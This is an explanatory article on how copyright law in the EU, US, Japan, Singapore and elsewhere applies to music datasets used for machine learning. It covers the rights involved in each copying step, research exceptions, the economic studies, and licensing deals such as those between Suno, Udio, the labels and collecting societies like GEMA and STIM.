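# Copyright and music datasets for machine learning: research exceptions, open licences and attribution

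## The rights in a recorded song and the copies a dataset makes

A music dataset is a collection of recordings, lyrics, scores or measurements used to train a machine learning system. Some of these systems analyse music by finding the beat, naming the chords or separating the voice from the band, a field called music information retrieval. Others generate music, such as the commercial services Suno and Udio, which turn a typed description into a finished song. Both kinds usually need many examples, and someone owns the rights to most of the useful ones. Suno told a US court in 2024 that it had trained on "essentially all music files of reasonable quality that are accessible on the open Internet" (quoted in Stober and Dornis, 2025, *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law*).

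Copyright applies here because a computer cannot learn from a song without copying it. The copying starts with the download and continues through most of the later stages. Copyright is essentially a set of rights to allow or refuse copying and a few related acts, so much of the legal position depends on who holds those rights and what the dataset's builders do with the files.

### Two works in one track

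A recorded song contains two works. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *How Songwriters, Composers, and Performers Get Paid*, the musical work is the composition and any lyrics, and the sound recording is the series of sounds that performers and producers captured on a particular occasion. Songwriters commonly assign the musical work to a music publisher, which collects the money and pays them a share. The record label commonly controls licensing of the sound recording. A collecting society, such as Germany's GEMA, may also license musical works and collect royalties for many songwriters and publishers at once.

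Many countries also give performers rights. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, administers a 1996 treaty that covers performers and "producers of phonograms". A producer is whoever takes responsibility for making the recording, often the label. Each group can authorise or refuse copying, distribution, rental and making available online. Performers can also insist on being identified and object to changes that would harm their reputation.

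The University of Oregon's *Sound Recordings* gives the example of Eric Clapton's recording of a Bob Marley song. Marley owned the song and RSO Records owned the recording, while Clapton owned neither. A dataset builder would need permission from both Marley and RSO, because every copy of the recording is also a copy of the song. A collection of lyrics contains no recording, so only the rights of the songwriters and their publishers apply.

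The two copyrights can also expire at different times. Ohio State University Libraries note that US law may protect a recording of a composition that is in the public domain, as is normally the case with recent recordings of Beethoven.

Lawsuits have also treated recordings and compositions separately. Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno and Udio in the United States in June 2024 over sound recordings, and Warner settled with Suno in November 2025, according to Brooklyn Law School's *Music Copyright in the Gen AI Age*. The settlement did not resolve the songwriters' claim against Suno. GEMA had meanwhile sued Suno in Munich over the compositions of six songs but not the recordings, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026), and it largely won on 31 July 2026.

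### One song from download to output

Suppose a team is picking songs to train a song generator, and one is a pop single that a label released last year.

The team makes its first copy when it downloads the file. The reproduction right in Article 2 of the European Union's *Directive 2001/29/EC* (2001) covers copies of every kind, however people make them, including temporary and partial copies. Authors, performers and record producers each hold this right separately, so one download can involve the rights of all three. American law is similar. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3 Generative AI Training* (pre-publication version, May 2025) says that assembling a dataset of copyrighted works clearly involves the right of reproduction. If the team saved a permanent copy from a service that only offers streaming (stream-ripping), it may also have broken separate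 rules against bypassing technical locks.

Next the team moves the file to its own servers, backs it up and perhaps cuts it into thirty-second clips. Each step makes another reproduction, and a clip can infringe just as a whole song can. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, deleting the data after training has no effect on whether the copying infringed. Processing often also strips out the tags that name the artist and the owner. Both US law and the European Union directive restrict the removal of this information, though under the directive a person is liable only if they act knowingly and have reason to know that the removal helps or hides an infringement.

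Models seldom work on audio files as people store them. The team may convert the song into spectrograms, which are pictures of how much energy the sound has at each frequency from moment to moment. Or it may convert the song into tokens using a neural audio codec, such as Meta's EnCodec, which reduces each short slice of sound to a few numbers that a decoder can turn back into audio. In US law, something can be a copy even if people can perceive the work in it only "with the aid of a machine or device", and the U.S. Copyright Office gives the JPEG as an example of a format that holds a picture as a list of numbers. By that reasoning, a set of tokens from which a decoder can rebuild the song is probably a copy of it, and so is a sufficiently detailed spectrogram, but a single figure for the tempo is not.

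Stober and Dornis argue that if a codec's decoder outputs detail that was missing from the tokens, that detail must have come from the music the codec was trained on. A team that uses a ready-made codec may therefore also be using parts of someone else's training data.

During training, the team copies the dataset onto fast storage and feeds it to the model in batches, each of which sits in the computer's memory for a short time. It is less certain whether such a brief copy counts as a copy in law. In the US, a copy has to last for "more than transitory duration". One American appeals court held that software loaded into memory for long enough to let a technician view it met that test, and another held that fragments of television stored in a buffer for 1.2 seconds did not. The European Union directive expressly exempts temporary copies if they are transient or incidental, are an essential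 part of a technological process, are made only for a network transmission or a lawful use, and have no independent economic significance. The dispute may matter little in practice, because the team also has longer-lasting copies on its disks.

If the team now posts the audio for other researchers, it needs a justification for sharing as well as one for its own copying. This applies in both the EU and the United States. WIPO defines making available to the public as letting people reach a work from a place and at a time that they choose individually, as an ordinary download page does. EU law treats making available as a separate right from distribution, which covers sale and other transfers of copies. In the United States, the U.S. Copyright Office lists giving away downloads to the public as an example of distribution.

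This is one reason some music datasets contain no audio. Simonetta, Ntalampiras and Avanzini (2020), in *ASMD*, describe a tool that downloads each recording from its official source, so they can share their own annotations freely without redistributing the recordings. Links-only datasets likewise leave out the audio and list only addresses, metadata or computed features. This spares the compilers one legal problem, but users still have to download the songs, and each user needs a legal basis for making those copies.

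Releasing the trained model is harder to classify. A model consists of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If the weights contain none of the song's expression, copying them copies nothing that copyright protects. But the model may have memorised the song, meaning that it retains the song in a form that lets a user generate recognisable parts. In that case, the U.S. Copyright Office sees a strong argument that every copy of the weights is also a copy of the song, even if the person making it had no part in the training. Courts disagree about whether weights can count as a copy in this way.

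Last, the model generates a track at a user's request. If the track is close enough to the original, it may infringe the reproduction right, and posting it online may infringe the right of communication to the public, which includes making available. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports that the court held Suno liable for outputs that recognisably contained protected elements of the compositions. US law lets anyone imitate a sound recording using entirely new sounds, so a publisher may have a good claim that a generated tune copies the composition even where the label has a weak claim over the recording.

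### Three ways a copy can be lawful

A music dataset can still avoid infringement. A copy is lawful if the material is unprotected, the owner has licensed the use, or an exception covers it.

Copyright protects original expression, not facts. In the United States the leading authority is *Feist*, a 1991 Supreme Court decision under which a claimant must show that the defendant copied original elements. A song's tempo, key and chart position are facts, and anyone may publish them. But software that detects tempo works on a copy of the audio, and researchers need a legal justification for that copy even if they keep only one number at the end. Measurements also become expression as they get more detailed. A note-by-note transcription of a melody, for example, is the composition in another notation. The EU also protects some databases in their own right, so taking a whole chart archive can raise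 a legal question that taking a single chart position doesn't.

Older music may be free to use because it is in the public domain, meaning that its copyright has expired or its owner has given it up. The 1996 treaty requires at least 50 years of protection for performers and record producers, and national laws can set longer terms. A team can use a track without permission on this basis only if both the composition and the recording are in the public domain.

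A licence is permission from the owner, on the owner's terms. For commercial music, which has no public licence attached, the team needs separate permission from the publisher's side and the label's side. Identifying a track also takes two codes, an ISWC for the musical work and an ISRC for the sound recording. Sometimes the permission comes from a statute instead. US law has a compulsory licence for reproducing and distributing musical works in audio form, for example on a CD, but it gives no right to copy an existing recording.

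Creative Commons (CC) licences are standard public licences through which an owner gives everybody permission in advance. Their terms come from a set of four elements. BY requires users to credit the creator. NC bars commercial use. SA requires anyone who shares an adaptation to put it under the same licence. ND lets people share the work but not adaptations of it. A licence cannot have both SA and ND, because SA sets terms for sharing adaptations and ND forbids sharing them. Simonetta and colleagues wrote in 2020 that most of the datasets in common use for music processing carried a CC licence, though copyright had kept some others closed or unreleased.

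An exception permits a use without the owner's consent. The United States has fair use, an open-ended defence that judges apply case by case on four statutory factors. EU law mostly lists particular permitted uses, which since 2019 have included two exceptions for text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of digital material to find information such as patterns. Many exceptions require lawful access, meaning that the person copying was entitled to reach the material. The "three-step test" in the 1996 treaty and the EU directive limits which exceptions lawmakers can create. Exceptions must be confined to certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the owner's legitimate interests.

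### One project in several countries

Copyright is territorial, which means that each country's law governs the acts that people do there. Copying the same songs for the same purpose could therefore be lawful in Japan and infringing in Britain. For example, a company that copies recordings to train a commercial program for labelling songs by genre cannot use Britain's statutory exception for computational analysis, which covers only non-commercial research. In Japan, Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act permits uses whose purpose is not the "enjoyment" of the work. Stober and Dornis think that this clearly includes data mining, though they add that the full scope of the provision is unsettled.

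In the Suno case, the company had trained its model in the United States, partly on music from YouTube, and offered the service to users in Germany. The Munich judges therefore applied US copyright law to the training and German law to the operation of the service, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) lists the four infringements they found: copying for training in the United States, copying through memorisation in the model in Germany, offering the model to the public, and the outputs. The court ordered Suno to stop making training copies of the six works in the United States, stop storing them in the model as parameters or other data structures, and stop offering that model in Germany, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250 000 euro penalty*. This is a first-instance judgment,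 and Suno still had time to appeal when The Freelance covered it on 7 September 2026.

A court in one country will not necessarily rule on acts in another. The picture agency Getty's British case against Stability AI, the company behind an image generator, partly failed for that reason, whereas the Munich judges based their jurisdiction over the American training on German legislation about collecting societies. A developer that moves its servers abroad may change which law governs the training, but not which law governs the outputs. Stober and Dornis write that outputs fall under the law of the place where they are generated, wherever the service is hosted.

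### Four views of what the rules should be

People who accept all of this still disagree about what dataset builders may do, or should be allowed to do. Some hold that learning from music needs no permission, because a model that learns patterns from songs does not take the expression that copyright protects. Most rights holders answer that developers must license all the commercial music they train on, since they copy whole works to build products that may compete with them. Others would give research its own exception, so that scientists can study commercial music without asking every owner, while companies follow stricter rules. Some also think researchers should train only on public-domain music and openly licensed music, which anyone may copy under the terms of a public licence.

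## The case that learning from music needs no permission

People who think that training needs no permission start from the fact that copyright protects original expression but leaves facts, ideas and styles free for anyone to use. They argue that software that analyses ten thousand songs to learn how drummers mark the beat, or where a chorus usually falls, is collecting patterns that no songwriter owns. The software has to copy the songs, but in their view nobody listens to the copies, and nobody buys or streams less music because of them.

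American courts have accepted this reasoning for several older technologies. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) cites cases in which judges let companies copy whole pictures, books and student papers to build image search, book search and plagiarism detection. EFF, a US civil liberties organisation, filed the brief in April 2026 to support Anthropic, which music publishers had sued for training its Claude language models on song lyrics. Generating new songs goes further than helping people find old ones, but EFF argues that this difference favours the developers, since copyright exists to encourage new work and people use these tools to create it. One example it gives is Bronze, a company that worked with the musicians Disclosure and Jai Paul on songs that never play the same way twice.

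Developers often add that a model keeps none of the works it learned from. In *The TDM equation*, a study that Google helped to commission, Thelle, Tranholm-Mikkelsen and Andersen (2026) write that a model "does not retain any training data". That claim is too strong, because the Munich judges found that Suno's model had memorised compositions. The argument works only for songs from which the model kept nothing but patterns.

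EFF also expects that if developers had to license everything, only a few very rich companies could afford the deals, and the few owners large enough to offer them would hold a veto. It points to Common Crawl, a nonprofit's free archive of web pages. At least 64% of the large language models published between 2019 and 2023 drew on the archive, and nobody could trace and pay the owners of everything in its 9.5 petabytes. Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, calls this kind of problem a "tragedy of the anticommons", in which so many people can refuse permission that a useful resource goes to waste.

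This argument applies only partly to music. The owners of commercial songs are much easier to find than the owners of old web pages, because publishers, labels and collecting societies sell licences. But one track can still need permission from several owners, and a university lab probably can't pay what a company like Suno can.

If training needed no permission, owners could still sue over outputs that copy their songs. Ueno (2024), in *'General Understanding' on AI and Copyright in Japan*, makes this point about Japanese law, which has the broadest training exception. Ueno, a law professor at Waseda University, sat on the committee that wrote Japan's official guidance. A claimant in Japan must show that the output is similar to the earlier work and depends on it. Under the guidance, dependence is ordinarily presumed if the model trained on the work, even if the user had never heard of the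 work. This makes a songwriter's case easier to prove, but the songwriter must first find the offending track.

### Japan's Article 30-4

Japan adopted the world's first exception for data analysis in 2009 and widened it in 2018. Under Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act, anyone may use a work in any way, to the extent necessary, if the purpose is neither to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments expressed in it nor to let someone else enjoy them. The article gives data analysis as an example and expressly includes the statistical analysis of sounds. AIPPI's *Generative AI Development & Copyright Protection* explains enjoyment as satisfying an intellectual or mental desire by viewing or similarly experiencing a work. Running a ballad through a chord detector, unlike playing it because it is moving, is therefore not enjoyment.

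Japan's exception is unusually generous, and Ueno has called the country a "Paradise for Machine learning". According to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), companies can rely on it for commercial products, owners cannot opt out, and the user does not need lawful access to the source. It can also cover sharing a dataset of works with others for analysis, so a Japanese lab might be able to share its audio where a European one would publish only links.

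Even if copyright law lets developers train models on music without permission, a website's terms may still bind them by contract. A developer that knowingly collects songs from a pirate site also runs a greater risk that a court will hold it responsible if its model later produces infringing music.

Article 30-4 mentions only works, a category that in Japan does not include recordings or performances. As translated in CRIC's *Copyright Law of Japan*, Article 102 extends the exception to performances and phonograms, so it covers the singer's and the label's rights as well as the songwriter's. Article 102 also governs later use of the copies, so an engineer who used the training set to play music at a party would lose the exception's protection.

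The harder cases involve mixed purposes. In its *General Understanding on AI and Copyright*, published in March 2024, a government subcommittee took the position that Article 30-4 does not apply if a purpose of enjoyment exists alongside the analysis. Its main example is a developer who gives an existing model extra training on certain works so that it will output all or part of their original expression. AXIES, a Japanese association for university computing, lists "intentional overtraining" among the practices that fall outside the exception. Extra training on a small amount of data may also fall outside it, even if the developer did not mean to reproduce anything.

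Some Japanese scholars reject this reading, arguing that analysis should always qualify because the article lists data analysis as an example of non-enjoyment use. Ueno finds the official position understandable, because another provision, Article 47-5, already deals with services that analyse works and show small parts of them in the results. One example is a plagiarism checker that displays the matching passage, and another might be a service that identifies a song and plays a few seconds of it.

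Even a purely analytical use loses the exception if it would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner". Everyone on the subcommittee agreed on one example, which was copying a database organised for analysis and offered for sale. If a label sold a creatively selected and labelled catalogue of isolated vocals for machine learning, a developer could not copy it for free. Bypassing technical blocks to rebuild the catalogue song by song might also fall outside the exception.

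Ueno stresses that this protects the catalogue, not the individual songs in it. In a later checklist, Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs tells owners that they can prevent unauthorised training on their works by selling those works as a training dataset. Ueno thinks this advice is likely to mislead people. The courts have not yet settled the scope of the proviso. Chambers describes newspaper publishers' suits against the AI search company Perplexity as the first to test it directly, and they were still pending in September 2026.

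Japan's 2026 reforms did not change Article 30-4. On 17 June, parliament passed a copyright amendment that gives performers and record companies a royalty when cafes and other businesses play their recordings, according to News On Japan's *Japan Expands Copyright to Include Background Music*. That same week, *Japan's 2026 IP plan moves AI copyright, piracy battles into growth strategy* (Sekiguchi, 2026) reported that the government had promised work on a transparency code and stronger civil remedies in its annual intellectual property plan.

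The code followed in August. It is voluntary, and companies that accept it must either follow each principle or explain why they don't. The principles include describing training data publicly and responding to owners who are preparing a lawsuit and ask whether a model was trained on their work. The code does not apply to people who only do research and never offer a system to the public.

### Singapore's section 244

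Singapore reaches a similar result without an enjoyment test. Sections 243 and 244 of its Copyright Act 2021 permit copying for "computational data analysis", and Allen & Gledhill's *MinLaw and IPOS seek feedback on AI and Singapore's IP regime* notes that the exception expressly recognises machine learning. The term covers both using a program to extract and analyse information from a work and using the work as an example of a type of information to make a program better at handling that type. The Act's illustration is training a program to recognise images by showing it images. Sound recordings count as works under the Act, and the exception also covers recordings of protected performances.

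Companies may use Singapore's exception for profit, but it has conditions that Japan's lacks. The user must have lawful access to the source and may use the copy only for analysis or preparing for it. If the source was an infringing copy, the exception normally protects only a user who didn't know that. The user may give copies to others only to let them check the results or collaborate on related research. A Singapore lab could share its recordings with a partner university but could not post them for anybody to download.

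Section 187 makes a contract term void if it excludes or restricts this use. Suppose a music library sells subscriptions and its terms forbid data mining. A subscriber can ignore that term, but someone who gets round the paywall has no lawful access and so cannot use the exception. Other terms of use still apply, and breaching them can make access unlawful, so whether a subscriber can rely on the exception may depend on whether a court treats a term as a ban on analysis or as a condition of access.

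Buying the music avoids most of these difficulties. Some developers overseas have destroyed books after training on them to strengthen a claim of fair use. Chee (2026), in *No need to destroy books in Singapore to legally use them*, reports experts' advice that developers in Singapore can train on legally obtained books without destroying them. By the same reasoning, a developer there could buy CDs, copy them for analysis and keep the discs.

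The government is now reconsidering the details of the exception. MinLaw and IPOS's *Public Consultation on AI and IP* (2026), from the law ministry and the intellectual property office, sought views on whether the exception's scope is clear enough and how lawful access and safeguards for owners should work in practice. It ran from 26 August to 5 November 2026, with section 244 still in force. In January, the Singapore Academy of Law's *Reform of the Computational Data Analysis Exception* (2026) had already examined the definition, including how it treats the expressive elements of a work or recording, a point that matters most for song generators.

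### What the economic studies measure

Two 2026 studies, both funded by technology companies, try to estimate the cost of restricting training in the EU. They concern the EU's general text and data mining (TDM) exception, which copyright owners can opt out of.

CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, and Google commissioned the study by Thelle and colleagues. It starts from an estimate that generative AI could add €1.2 trillion a year to EU output after ten years of adoption, plus €450 billion from producing AI and using it in research. It then estimates that tighter rules would put €600 billion a year at risk. Of this, €275 billion would come from weaker models, €175 billion from slower adoption, €90 billion from lost research and €60 billion from lost AI development.

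Those numbers depend heavily on the study's assumptions. The €175 billion is the cost of a one-year delay in adoption, and the study assumes that delay rather than estimating it. The starting figure of €1.2 trillion corresponds to about 0.8% of extra productivity growth a year, but the study estimates a gain of only about 0.35% after subtracting growth that AI would replace.

The evidence that excluding copyrighted material makes models worse is also weaker than it appears. It comes mainly from Apertus, a Swiss language model whose developers fine-tuned it on two versions of the same data. The model scored 0.51 on MMLU, a reasoning test, with the full data and 0.25 after the developers removed material with restrictive licences. MMLU has four options per question, so guessing would score about 0.25, and the filtered model may have failed only at this exam format. Thelle and colleagues acknowledge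 that the filter made almost no difference on simpler tasks. The developers also filtered only the fine-tuning data, so the experiment did not compare a model trained entirely without copyrighted material with one trained on everything.

Their study also cites a 2025 comparison by Peukert, in which countries with broader copyright exceptions produced more AI papers, code, patents and new companies. This correlation between group averages cannot show whether the exceptions caused the difference. The United States has fair use, but it also has far more venture capital and most of the largest technology firms.

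Meta funded Biga's study, which the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, published in September. Biga estimates that letting owners opt out would preserve €942 billion of additional EU output by 2035 compared with requiring developers to get permission first, and that an exception with no opt-out would add another €258 billion. The sum is €1.2 trillion, the same figure Thelle and colleagues give for the whole gain from adopting generative AI under the present opt-out rules. If both totals measure the same gain, Biga's result implies that a licensing regime would eliminate all of it, which is hard to believe.

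Biga acknowledges more openly than most advocates that easier access for developers means smaller direct benefits for the owners of the data. Both headline totals cover the whole economy, so they don't show how much would be lost if developers had to license songs but could still mine everything else.

### Does a song generator only analyse songs?

A beat tracker fits the theory easily, but a song generator fits less well because its developers train it specifically to make music people will enjoy.

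The wording of Article 30-4 probably still favours the developer. The relevant purpose is enjoyment of the thoughts or sentiments expressed in "that work", meaning the particular song the developer copied. Someone who enjoys a newly generated ballad is not enjoying any ballad in the training set unless the new one reproduces its original expression. A general generator can therefore qualify, but not one that a developer has tuned to reproduce particular songs.

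Purpose is hard to prove, though. Under the Japanese guidance, outputs that overlap with training songs do not ordinarily show that the developer had enjoyment in mind during training, but overlaps that happen "remarkably frequently" may count as one piece of evidence. The guidance includes "remarkably" because Ueno warned that developers might otherwise feel they had to prevent every frequent overlap before they could rely on the exception. A Japanese court might therefore excuse the kind of training that the Munich judges condemned and still find that the outputs infringed.

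Rosati (2025), in *Copyright Exceptions and Fair Use Defences for AI Training*, argues that mining can be only part of training a model, and that no exception or fair use defence fully covers unlicensed training. The argument is a serious problem for developers in Europe, where the exceptions cover only mining. It has less force in Japan, because Article 30-4 extends to any use without a purpose of enjoyment, whether or not it counts as analysis. In Singapore, the second part of the definition seems to fit a song generator fairly well, because the developer uses songs as examples to improve how a program works with songs, although the Act's illustration is about recognising things rather than making them.

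Imitating voices also complicates the argument that training needs no permission. A fan who trains a model on one singer's recordings wants people to hear that singer, which sounds a lot like enjoyment. Chambers' *Trade Marks & Copyright 2025* (2025) explains that Japanese law treats a style as an idea, so imitating it does not infringe, but that a developer who trains a model to imitate one creator may still have a purpose of enjoyment. Performers' rights offer the singer little help because they cover particular performances and don't readily extend to new recordings in a similar voice. The singer might do better with the right of publicity, which protects the power of a famous person's identity to attract customers.

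### The musicians' objection

The publishers suing Anthropic object that this theory leaves out the harm to musicians. According to the summary of their case in EFF's brief, AI models produce "digital facsimiles of human authorship" at the push of a button, and those songs compete with the ones the models learned from. Spotify, for example, pays rights holders in proportion to their share of listening, so every play of a generated song leaves human songwriters with a smaller share, even if the new song copies nobody.

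EFF replies that copyright has never protected anyone against songs that merely sound similar. No author owns a genre, and a human band that imitates a popular style also takes a share of the streams. EFF adds that the court should judge only Anthropic's own use of the lyrics, which was to build a general-purpose text generator, and not what customers later do with it. It argues that Congress should write any new rules the technology requires. EFF also recalls that portrait painters feared the camera but then earned new income by selling photographic reproductions of their paintings.

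The point about style is strong, although American judges have disagreed over whether competition from non-infringing songs can count against fair use. The point about general-purpose tools is much weaker for music generators. Claude does many things besides writing lyrics, but Suno's main product is finished songs, so it is harder to argue that only Suno's customers compete with other songs.

Japan's subcommittee argued over the same problem, with the Beatles as one of its examples. In that example, a developer trains a model only on Beatles songs, and the model then produces large amounts of music in their style without repeating any melody or lyric. Most members thought this would not unreasonably prejudice the owners' interests. Several disagreed strongly enough to have their view recorded in the main text, arguing that displacing demand for a particular creator could be enough to cause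 such prejudice.

Ueno sides with the majority, reasoning that the harm does not come from taking anything that copyright protects. Japanese law already lets programmers study a rival's software and use its ideas to build a competing product. Ueno also worries that the stricter reading would discourage people from building specialised models. On this view, a film composer who loses commissions to a model trained only on their own scores has no copyright claim until the model reproduces something they wrote.

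## The case that all commercial music should be licensed

A film composer in that position would have a claim from the start if developers needed permission to train. Labels, publishers, collecting societies and many musicians want that rule for all commercial music. They argue that a song generator, unlike a search engine or a beat tracker, earns money by selling songs in the same market as the music it copied. STIM, Sweden's collecting society for songwriters and publishers, warns in *Why should I, as a songwriter, allow my works to be included* that unlicensed services could undermine its members' incomes if they continue for long.

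Suno has revenue it could share with musicians. By September 2026 it had more than 2 million paying subscribers, and in February its annual recurring revenue had passed $300 million, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026). The losses to human musicians are harder to measure. CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, predicts that AI could take up to 24% of music creators' revenue by 2028, a figure it repeats in *STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence*. CISAC's members sell licences, so it has an interest in the forecast. GEMA rates AI music a "high risk" to its revenue, but its total payments are still growing, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Germany’s GEMA paid out $1.3B to rightsholders in 2025, up 1.4% YoY*. Musicians in particular lines of work, such as background music, could still be losing income.

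Copyright owners also want the power to refuse a licence. GEMA (2024) says in its AI charter that copyright gives creators "the sole right to decide on the use of their works". On this view, a songwriter may refuse to license work to a music generator simply because they dislike it, as they may with an advertiser.

The argument from consent covers many more uses than the argument from competition. STIM's *Reservation for text and data mining for use in artificial intelligence* forbids unlicensed use of its members' works even for recommendation algorithms and for collecting metadata and statistics. GEMA accepts that tools for analysis and transcription do not compete with the music they were trained on, but it still sells licences for training them. Under the argument from consent, a lab that builds a chord detector therefore needs permission, even though it takes no sales from anyone.

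Suno has supplied the best evidence that a company can build a commercial generator under licence. On 9 September 2026 it released a new generation of models, v6, and began retiring the old ones. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models*, Suno says it trained v6 from scratch without any data from Universal or Sony and calls it its best model yet. But Constantin (2026) points out in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* that Suno has not disclosed which catalogues it used or how much music they contained. Suno also had an advantage that a newcomer would not have, because it applied technical lessons and data on users' preferences from its earlier models, which were trained on unlicensed recordings.

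### Universal with Udio, Warner with Suno

The two best-known deals both ended lawsuits. In late October 2025, Universal Music Group (2025) announced that Udio would pay it a settlement and license its recordings and publishing. Udio promised a new subscription service in 2026, using a model trained on authorised and licensed music. Until then, the existing service would continue as a "walled garden", where users can play and share their songs on Udio but cannot take them elsewhere. Udio stopped downloads immediately, and Newsday reported a backlash from Udio's users.

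Warner settled with Udio in November and with Suno a few days later. Suno agreed to replace its models with licensed ones, end downloads for free users and cap them for paying users, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group strikes ‘landmark’ deal with Suno*. Songs made on Suno can therefore still reach streaming services, where they compete with human recordings for listeners. Universal has refused to accept this. One of its executives indicated in February 2026 that the walled garden was a key reason it had not settled with Suno, according to Music Business Worldwide's *After Universal, Warner, and Merlin deals, now Udio inks licensing agreement*. Warner's approach allows more of this competition than Universal's does, in return for a share of the revenue.

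Udio has since added licences from Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels, and the publisher Kobalt. In April 2026, however, its new service had not launched and Sony was still suing it. Other companies have taken licences without a lawsuit to settle. Universal Music Group (2026) signed with ElevenLabs, an AI audio company, in September for a platform where fans can remix tracks by participating artists. Spotify plans a similar tool for early 2027 and is considering a price of $4 to $5 a month, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026).

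So a market exists, but we can learn little from it about what training on music is worth. Suno will not disclose its financial terms. Suno and Udio also negotiated while facing possible damages of up to $150,000 per recording, so they were probably paying partly to end lawsuits.

### Whether the musicians agreed, and what they earn

Warner promised that its artists and songwriters could choose whether Suno's users may put their names, images, voices and compositions into new songs. That promise concerns the model's output. For training, Suno's chief product officer said that Warner itself "figured out which music to hand over".

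Labels have a legal reason to treat voice clones and training differently. A record contract usually deals with copyright and seldom gives the label wide rights over an artist's image, so a label that licensed a voice clone without asking could be liable, as Complete Music Update's *Warner Music boss outlines AI strategy of “legislate, litigate and license”* (2025) explains. But the label often already controls the copyright in the recording. In June 2026, Complete Music Update's *As majors sign more and more AI deals, creator organisations come together* (2026) reported that the major companies were not seeking general consent before licensing music for training. Universal's deal with Udio may be more generous. According to Electronic Groove's *UMG and Udio resolve lawsuit, announce AI music platform for 2026*, artists can opt in to both training and remixing and be paid for each, although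 the companies' joint announcement did not promise this.

That June, 31 organisations of artists, songwriters and managers published an open letter to labels and publishers, which Music Business Worldwide printed in full. The organisations complained that companies were opting musicians in by default and making AI clauses a standard condition of new contracts. They wanted specific consent, which musicians could refuse without penalty, and a clear statement of how much money goes to the creator, the label and the AI company. Annabella Coldrick, who heads the British managers' association, told the labels, "These rights are not yours to sell." IFPI, the record companies' trade body, replied that its members had sued infringers and developed licences to protect artists, but did not answer the complaint about default consent. The American Federation of Musicians had already sued Universal and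 Warner that month, alleging that they licensed its members' recordings to Udio and Suno without paying or crediting the players.

Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, told staff in September that artists and songwriters would share in the revenue from Suno's subscribers, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026). Suno pays its partners a portion of its revenue and leaves them to divide it. MusicRadar's *Suno has rebuilt its AI music models from scratch with licensed music* notes that neither Warner nor BMG, another licensor, has disclosed how much individuals will get. After the Universal deal, the Music Artists Coalition, a US group, asked whether labels would set the new income against artists' old debts, such as unrecovered advances, which could leave a musician with none of the money they earned from training.

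Smaller companies may offer artists more choice. Under a deal between Suno and the distributor Believe, artists who consent to participate will be paid, according to Music Week's *Suno rolls out new generation of AI music models*.

Companies often sign licences for music that other people wrote or played, which weakens the claim that licensing puts creators in control. This does not help the case of a developer who asked nobody for permission.

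### Licences from GEMA and STIM

Collecting societies also offer licences. GEMA introduced one for generative AI in September 2024, and its *Two components* sets out the terms. Any company that offers a generative service in Germany is supposed to pay 30% of the net income from it, including subscription fees. The licence doesn't cover rights in recordings, so the developer would have to pay the labels separately.

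A service with little or no income still pays a minimum, which depends on how much music it generates. The charge is the same wherever the model was trained.

GEMA's second component applies when somebody uses generated music again, for example as background music in a shop or on a streaming platform. GEMA wants its members to receive at least as much from this use as they would if people had written the song entirely. It argues that generated music contains protectable elements of the works in the training set. That will be true of some outputs, but a generated song may resemble no particular work, and then copyright in the output would not entitle GEMA to the money. Developers could still agree to pay it by contract. Suno did not respond to GEMA's repeated requests to take a licence, according to GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators*, and the dispute went to the Munich court.

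STIM followed in 2025 with a licence that covers both the composition and the recording. It lets developers copy the music to prepare and train a model and to extract general patterns from it. Developers pay a mix of licensing fees and revenue shares, according to CDO Magazine. The first to sign was Songfox, a Stockholm startup whose users make covers and new songs.

STIM divides the training money equally among all the works in the licence. It divides the money from generated songs by influence estimation, a set of methods for estimating which training tracks shaped an output. When the estimate is unreliable, STIM instead divides that money according to how the works were used in the training data. The licence requires a neutral outside company to do the estimating, and STIM's preferred provider was a startup called Sureel. Warner has since bought Sureel, according to the University of Georgia's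 *Warner Music Group Acquires Sureel AI to Protect Artists’ Image, Work*. If Warner's music were in a licensed model, a Warner subsidiary would help decide how much Warner earned.

STIM could include recordings only by keeping the scheme small. It generally does not control recordings, so it began with a limited group of members who own both their songs and their recordings, as STIM's *What should I do if I want my music to be included* explains. A developer who wants to use recordings from the Swedish charts will still have to ask the labels for permission.

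GEMA also sells PLAI, a ready-made dataset for tools that analyse or transcribe music, which includes the audio, the metadata and the rights in both compositions and recordings. The first customer, the transcription company Klangio, received about 178,000 recordings in 60 genres, according to Interspace Music's *GEMA Launches Copyright-Cleared Music Dataset for AI Training*. Of these products, PLAI is the closest to what a music information retrieval lab needs, and it shows that owners can clear rights in bulk when they want to.

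### What governments have done

Australia has gone furthest in refusing developers an exception. Its attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, ruled out a text and data mining exception in October 2025. The government then asked an advisory group to consider whether to create a paid collective licence for AI or leave copyright owners and developers to make voluntary deals.

India may instead make licensing compulsory for both sides. In December 2025 a committee convened by the industry ministry proposed that developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed, in return for royalties, and that owners could not refuse. A government-appointed body would set the rates, and one central organisation would collect the money and distribute it through the societies. The proposal was a working paper for public comment and did not change the law. It would give musicians an income from training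 but remove the control that GEMA claims for them in its charter, so people who want payment and those who want consent could reasonably disagree about it.

In a consultation that opened in December 2024, the UK government preferred an exception that would let companies train on any work unless the owner opted out. Musicians campaigned against it, and most respondents wanted licences to be required in all cases. In March 2026 the government reported to Parliament that it no longer had a preferred option, so commercial developers in Britain gained no new exception.

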